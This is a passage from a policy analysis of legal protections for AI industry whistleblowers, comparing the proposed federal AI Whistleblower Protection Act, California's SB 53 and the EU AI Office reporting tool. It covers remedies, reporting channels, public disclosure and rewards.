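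If the Labor Department hasn't decided within 180 days, the worker may go to federal court and request a jury trial. But the bill specifies the burdens of proof only for Labor Department complaints and leaves open which ones apply in court. Gitau and colleagues summarise the time limits as six years from the retaliation or three from discovering the facts, whichever is later, up to a maximum of ten, but those limits apply to court actions. The aviation statute allows only 90 days for the initial complaint, and the bill doesn't set a longer period, so a worker who waited a year would probably lose the claim.

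A worker who wins their case would get their job back with the same seniority, double their lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. The bill would also prevent employers from using a contract to force the dispute into arbitration, a private alternative to court.

Employers have not argued much against these terms. Bullock and Arnold had seen no substantial industry opposition to the bill by June 2025. Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework* (2026), written for employers about the Great American AI Act draft, calls the same remedies "substantial". The law firm advises employers to check that their whistleblower policies cover AI concerns, but does not argue against the provisions.

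Few workers obtain a formal ruling. For fiscal years 2018 to 2023, the GAO reported 4,773 outcomes in favour of workers who complained to OSHA of retaliation, under all the laws it enforces. OSHA found reasonable cause to believe that the employer had retaliated in only 203 of them, about 4%, and the rest were settlements. For most AI workers, then, the bill's remedies would matter as a starting point for bargaining.

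### The problem of equity

Gitau and colleagues want the double back pay provision to mention equity explicitly. They cite self-reported data in which Anthropic engineers' median pay is about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. The table applies those figures to a worker who is out of a job for one year, before interest and any deduction for earnings elsewhere.

| | Equity is 44% of pay | Equity is 57% of pay |
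| --- | --- | --- |
| Equity lost in the year | $245,000 | $317,000 |
| Other pay lost in the year | $312,000 | $240,000 |
| Double back pay without equity | $624,000 | $479,000 |
| Double back pay with equity | $1,114,000 | $1,114,000 |

Including equity adds between $490,000 and $635,000 to the award. Gitau and colleagues suggest that the current remedy might cover only 20–30% of the harm, but that estimate is too low for a year's lost pay. Equity makes up about half of that pay, so doubling the rest yields between 86% and 112% of what the worker lost.

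The shortfall becomes serious when a worker also loses shares built up over several years. Kokotajlo stood to lose about $1.7 million to $2 million, roughly three to four times the one-year award without equity and more than one and a half times the award that includes equity.

More generous back pay would not have helped Kokotajlo, however. He had resigned, so OpenAI owed him none, and his shares had already vested. Gitau and colleagues think the bill would probably let a worker recover vested equity. But recovery would require that the company took the equity because of a protected report, and OpenAI threatened Kokotajlo's shares because he would not sign a contract. Sayidali and colleagues propose a sentence that would expressly define equity clawbacks as retaliation, but it might have the same limitation. A ban modelled on Rule 21F-17 looks like the better remedy for a case like his,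 at least where the contract restricts protected reports.

The back pay amendment would do more for people with unvested equity. Gitau and colleagues say courts have treated such losses as speculative, and they cite *Shah v. Skillz Inc.*, in which a California court held that stock options are not wages. A company could fairly object that the amendment doesn't say when a court should value the shares. If a private company's shares tripled in value during a long case, doubling their final value would give the worker a windfall, while using their value on the day of dismissal would ignore the growth the worker had missed.

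A company could also punish a whistleblower without taking any shares, by excluding them from the next share sale. Employees of private AI companies often depend on the company to arrange these sales. The bill's ban on discriminating "in any other manner" might cover such exclusion, but an explicit ban would be safer.

### Timing, visas and penalties

California presumes that an employer has retaliated if it punishes a worker within 90 days of a protected report, unless the employer proves otherwise. Gitau and colleagues want the same rule in the federal bill. Sayidali and colleagues describe a case where it might have helped. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of the executive's objections to a product launch. The company said it dismissed the executive for sex discrimination against a male employee, which the executive denies. If the objections counted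 as protected reports, the rule would have required OpenAI to show that the dismissal was not retaliation.

The presumption would probably add only a little to the contributing-factor test, under which suspicious timing is already useful evidence. An employer could also avoid it by waiting until day 91. Companies could object that workers who expect to be fired might file a report to protect themselves, but the reasonable-belief requirement limits that tactic.

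Visa protection would fill a larger gap. Many frontier AI workers hold H-1B or other visas that depend on their employer's sponsorship, so being fired can end their right to stay in the country. Double back pay does little for a worker who has to leave before the Labor Department decides the case. Gitau and colleagues would treat withdrawing sponsorship in response to a report as retaliation, and would give workers with a credible case permission to work and protection from deportation for up to two years, renewable while the complaint is pending. They call the POWER Act direct precedent, but that act is also only a proposal. The amendment would bring immigration policy into a bill that has so far attracted both parties, which may be the strongest practical reason to pursue it separately.

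Interim injunctions would let workers keep their jobs while a case continues. Gitau and colleagues borrow the idea from California, where the Labor Commissioner can ask a court for an order after finding reasonable cause to believe someone is breaking the law. The aviation statute lets the Labor Department order provisional reinstatement after a similar finding, so the AI bill may contain part of this remedy. OSHA made only 23 such findings in fiscal year 2023, so either version would help few people unless officials made them more often.

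The bill has no fines, so a company that retaliates pays only what it owes the worker. Gitau and colleagues propose fines for each violation of up to $10,000 for individuals and 1% of worldwide annual revenue for organisations. For a company with revenue of $5 billion, that is $50 million, almost three times the J.P. Morgan penalty and far more than any likely award of back pay. Fines that large would probably deter big companies better than the other remedies, but Congress would have to define a violation carefully. If a company had 500 restrictive NDAs, roughly the number that departing OpenAI employees may have signed, and a ban counted each one as a separate violation, the maximum fine would be five times the company's annual revenue.

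Criminal penalties are harder to justify. Retaliating against someone who gives law enforcement truthful information about a federal offence already carries up to ten years in prison under federal law. Gitau and colleagues propose up to one year for managers who knowingly and wilfully retaliate against AI whistleblowers, and expect that the threat of prosecution would usually be enough to deter them. But they raise the maximum to five years if the whistleblower disclosed a substantial and specific danger, even when nobody used or threatened force. Most of the warnings the bill is meant to protect concern such dangers, so the heavier sentence would apply to ordinary cases. Congress could reserve it for violence and still hold executives personally accountable through the one-year offence.

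## Designing reporting channels that insiders will use

A whistleblower law protects insiders only if they report to a recipient the law allows. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lets covered safety staff report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, anyone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act allows reports to the US Attorney General, regulators, law enforcement agencies, members and committees of Congress, and people at the company with authority to deal with the misconduct. Neither protects someone who tells a journalist, a watchdog group or the public.

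California's list is also unclear. Luskin points out that SB 53 doesn't specify whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one, or whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives companies' own incident reports but isn't on the list. According to LawAI, an employee may report a violation to that office under section 1102.5, but must go elsewhere to report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law.

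### Trade secrets and a government office

The main argument for a short list of recipients is that it protects trade secrets. Besides its warning about poached employees, LawAI argues that developers would have less reason to invest in research if competitors could soon obtain any breakthrough. Criminals or foreign governments could also use published details of a dangerous capability to reproduce it.

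LawAI proposes a secure government office or hotline for AI warnings. Federal laws on railway and road transport safety already direct agencies to set up similar reporting processes. LawAI would prefer an agency with experience handling sensitive AI information to run it, and in 2025 it suggested the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Bullock and Arnold wrote in their comments to California's working group that handling a warning well may matter even more than protecting the person who gives it. They expect that without such an office, there would be no clear chain of command for passing the warning to people who could use it.

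LawAI also suggests that the office could be the only protected route, at least for reports of danger. That would go too far, because an engineer who told a manager first would have no protection, even though the manager might fix the problem the same day. LawAI does not seem committed to this version, since Bullock and Arnold later praised the federal bill, which also protects internal reports.

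An office that takes reports of dangers that break no law would also need a change in trade secret law, because the existing immunity for disclosing secrets to officials in confidence covers only reports of suspected violations. Ganz and Koch (2026) recommend immunity from civil and criminal liability for every protected disclosure in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, the joint guide from AIWI and CARMA. Without that immunity, an employee could keep their job and still be sued over the information they gave the office.

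### Going public when officials do nothing

A secure reporting office is of little use if its officials cannot act. According to LawAI's analysis of SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law. No federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks either. A tester could therefore report a dangerous but lawful model through the correct channel without the report leading to any action.

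Gitau and colleagues would therefore protect an insider who goes public in any of three situations:

- the insider has already reported internally or externally, and nobody has taken adequate action within a reasonable period;
- the insider reasonably believes there is an imminent and serious danger to public safety or health;
- the insider reasonably believes that reporting through those channels would be futile, or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence.

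The protection would not cover classified information. Gitau and colleagues argue that insiders must currently either stay inside channels that may not work or go public and lose all protection. They also present public disclosure as an alternative to heavier regulation, since companies could innovate freely while insiders alerted the public to any danger.

Article 15 of the European Union's Whistleblower Directive already protects some public disclosures under similar conditions, including an exception for emergencies and risks of irreversible damage. The American proposal by Gitau and colleagues is broader in three ways. It covers dangers that involve no breach of law. It would accept an unanswered internal report as grounds for going public, whereas in Europe a person who relies on official inaction must have reported to the authorities. Its exceptions for retaliation and futility also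 extend to internal reports, while the European ones concern only reports to the authorities. Read literally, the American version would let an employee who feared their manager's reaction go straight to a newspaper without trying a regulator.

Bullock and Arnold call the federal bill's narrower list sensible because they fear a broader law could let disgruntled employees pass secrets to competitors without punishment.

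AIWI and CARMA have not settled on a position. Ganz and Koch also co-wrote the proposal to protect public disclosure, yet in their guide, published the same month, they decline to recommend such protection because it is "unprecedented in the US". "Unprecedented" is too strong. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled for a federal air marshal who had told a reporter about cuts to marshals on overnight flights. The Whistleblower Protection Act, the source of the AI bill's danger test, protected that disclosure. The precedent covers government employees, so it does not settle what Congress should do about private companies with trade secrets, but Congress could build on it.

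The case for protection is strongest in an emergency, when waiting months for an agency could defeat the purpose of the warning. Outside emergencies, Congress could follow the European rule and require whistleblowers to report to the authorities first, with a fixed deadline for the authorities to respond. Congress could also protect the warning but not the disclosure of technical details. The public can learn that a company released a model after it failed a bioweapons test without learning which prompts made it fail.

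### The Californian and European channels

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to provide a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can anonymously report catastrophic risks or violations of the act's transparency rules. The company must update the whistleblower every month and share reports and responses with its officers and directors every quarter, leaving out anyone the report accuses.

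OpenAI published an internal whistleblowing policy in October 2024. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported in December 2025 that Anthropic was about to become the second major AI company to publish one.

LawAI expects that companies will often be able to work out who sent an anonymous internal report, especially if they open the channel only to safety staff. If five people tested a model for biological risks, a report about the results probably came from one of them. SB 53 doesn't expressly forbid the company to investigate which one. It also doesn't define "reasonable", so a company could put its own lawyers, who owe their duty to the company, in charge of the channel. Ganz and Koch recommend a channel that is independent of both executives and the legal team, preferably under the board's control.

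For reports to the state, SB 53 relies on an existing hotline. A California Senate analysis notes that the Attorney General's office already had to maintain it for people with information about possible legal violations. Covered employees may now also use it to report catastrophic risks. The Attorney General refers calls to the appropriate authority for review and possible investigation.

LawAI criticises the state channels for having no anonymity or confidentiality requirements. This is somewhat too harsh on confidentiality, since SB 53 exempts employees' reports from public records requests and the older hotline law requires officials to keep a caller's identity confidential during their initial review. But neither law guarantees a way to report anonymously and still answer an investigator's questions.

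The Office of Emergency Services must also accept reports of critical safety incidents from members of the public. A contractor or outside evaluator could use this route, but SB 53 would not protect them from retaliation. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

The European Commission's AI Office opened a more specialised channel, the *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, in November 2025. It is for people with a professional connection to providers of general-purpose AI models or of other AI systems that the office supervises. They include contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies as well as employees, according to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026). People outside the EU can use the tool too.

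Whistleblowers can send the EU AI Office a report and any supporting documents in an EU language, then use a secure inbox to answer officials' questions without giving their names. The office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days, to say within fourteen whether it can handle the case, and to report on any follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases. According to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), three staff members receive all reports, and the office needs the whistleblower's consent before it shares identifying information with third parties. AIWI, which advised on the channel's policies, says it cannot verify these protections in practice.

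Insiders who choose the wrong form may have to identify themselves. The European Commission also runs a general complaints service, and its *AI Act Complaints Tool* requires the complainant's identity and contact details.

The EU tool also invites reports of activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health or public trust, whereas the directive protects only reports of breaches. A person who reports a lawful danger would therefore have to rely mainly on anonymity. For Californian employees, there is also a risk that US trade secret immunity won't apply. It mentions only federal, state and local officials, so it probably doesn't cover a report sent directly to Brussels.

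Even so, the EU design looks better for an insider who mainly fears being identified. The AI Office also has stronger powers than California's Office of Emergency Services, because since August 2026 it has been able to demand information and, where necessary, access to models. Earlier that year, it had about 140 staff, 40 of them working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

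It is not yet known whether insiders trust either system. California's Attorney General must publish anonymised information about employee reports every year from January 2027. The Commission does not appear to have released any figures for its tool.

### Evidence from 30 well-known whistleblowers

No figures are available from AI channels, so the best available evidence comes from other fields. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) chose 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers by the Government Accountability Project and Wikipedia. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. Using interviews, news reports and academic work, they filled in 58 fields about each case, including the whistleblower's motives, who received the reports and what happened afterwards. They know of only one other paper devoted to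 designing AI whistleblower policy, Henry Wu's *AI Whistleblowers* (2025), which they describe as more theoretical.

At least 17 of the whistleblowers (57%) suffered retaliation. Three more may have, which would raise the share to 67%, but the information about them is incomplete. Between 20% and 30% lost their jobs unfairly, and four people received death threats. At least 87% had some moral motive, though at least a third also seemed to hold a grudge. Half of the first reports went outside the organisation, compared with at least 83% of the last reports.

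Only four people, or 13%, sought anonymity. The true share among whistleblowers could be much higher, because someone who stays anonymous is less likely to become famous. Suppose that half of all whistleblowers seek anonymity, but those who don't are seven times as likely to appear on a list of notable cases. In a random sample from that list, only about 13% would have sought anonymity. Beri and Baker accept that this bias probably explains much of their result. They also suspect that distress led some people to make poor decisions about anonymity, though this suspicion rests largely on their general impression of the cases.

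The sample may also exaggerate both retaliation and the movement from internal to outside recipients, because someone whose company quickly fixes a problem after an internal report is unlikely to become well known. Beri and Baker note that a British study without the same bias towards famous cases also found this movement, which makes that finding more credible. Half of the people in the sample first reported internally, so a law that protected only reports to a government office would have left many of them unprotected when they first spoke up.

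The sample also includes only people who spoke up and succeeded. At least 43% of them feared retaliation, and at least 40% doubted that anyone would act on their report. People who stayed silent may have had stronger fears, but the study cannot measure those fears or show which protection would have led them to speak up.

Beri and Baker make ten recommendations for an AI whistleblower office, and the cases support some of them much better than others.

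| Recommendation | Support from the 30 cases | Other support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay whistleblowers a large share of the penalty | Weak: only four used a process that could have paid them | Economic theory, experiments and the SEC programme |
| Set penalties high enough to offset the gains from breaking the law | None | Economic theory |
| Ban retaliation | 57–67% suffered it | The Dodd-Frank Act as a model |
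| Offer witness protection after violent threats | Four people received death threats | None |
| Accept anonymous reports | None: few sought anonymity | Reasoning about how to prevent retaliation |
| Protect identities with strong cybersecurity | None | The same reasoning |
| Give the office enough staff and money | Indirect: at least 40% doubted that anyone would act | Criticism of SEC staffing |
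| Publicise the office | None | Slow starts at the SEC and commodities regulator |
| Build trust in the office | At least 40% doubted that anyone would act | The same slow starts |
| Advise potential whistleblowers | An impression that many were distressed | A study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers |

The ban on retaliation has the best support. Accepting anonymous reports is still sensible because employers find it harder to punish someone they can't identify, but this recommendation rests on that reasoning rather than on the data.

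### Whether to pay whistleblowers

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Beri and Baker recommend a similar programme for AI, with a higher percentage if the penalties are too small to provide enough incentive. They draw on an economic model by Yehonatan Givati, in which the best reward rises with what the company gains by breaking the law and what the whistleblower stands to lose by reporting it. The reward should stay below the penalty, because otherwise the company and an employee could agree to break the law, pay the penalty, collect the larger reward and share the profit.

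Rewards may encourage false reports. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in fiscal year 2024 and made awards to only 47 people. Beri and Baker reply that the number of false reports matters less than how often they lead regulators to punish innocent companies. Frequent mistakes would give companies less reason to obey the law, but a careful office can prevent them. This is a good answer to the concern about compliance, but the office would still have to check the reports. Beri and Baker cite criticism that the SEC has only 30 to 50 people to sort its tips, and an AI office would need staff who can understand a model evaluation.

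Rewards could also weaken people's moral reasons for reporting. Beri and Baker cite a review by Niklas Wallmeier, who found that rewards make people more likely to report but that experimental results conflict on whether money displaces moral motives. In the pharmaceutical study, whistleblowers who could receive 15% to 25% of the money recovered still named integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives, although people may prefer to give those reasons. On balance the evidence favours rewards, but it doesn't come from AI companies.

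Reward programmes can also influence how companies respond to internal reports. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) describes a pilot programme that the Justice Department began in 2024. A company that reports itself within 120 days of an internal complaint, and meets the other conditions, gets a presumption that the department will not prosecute. The presumption applies even if the whistleblower reached the department first, so the company has a reason to investigate complaints quickly.

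SB 53 offers no rewards, and a share of its penalties would be small by the standards of the AI industry. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. If a whistleblower received 10% to 30% of that, as under the SEC's program, the reward would be $100,000 to $300,000. The larger amount is roughly one year of equity for an Anthropic engineer on median pay, and 15% to 18% of what Daniel Kokotajlo stood to lose at OpenAI. A single violation would not qualify for a reward under the SEC's rules, which require penalties of more than $1 million.

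An earlier version of the bill would have allowed much larger rewards. Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. A whistleblower's share of that amount would have been $1 million to $3 million, and the upper end is more than Kokotajlo's entire stake.

Even a higher penalty would not help an insider who reports a lawful danger, because without a violation there is no penalty to share. Rewards could encourage reports of concealed incidents or false safety statements, but not the warnings about unregulated risks that prompted the 2024 letter. Gitau and colleagues mention another possible incentive, accelerated vesting, which would give a whistleblower unvested shares early. Its value would not depend on a fine, so it could cover warnings about lawful dangers. But they propose it as a remedy for retaliation, so it would go only to people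 their companies had already punished.
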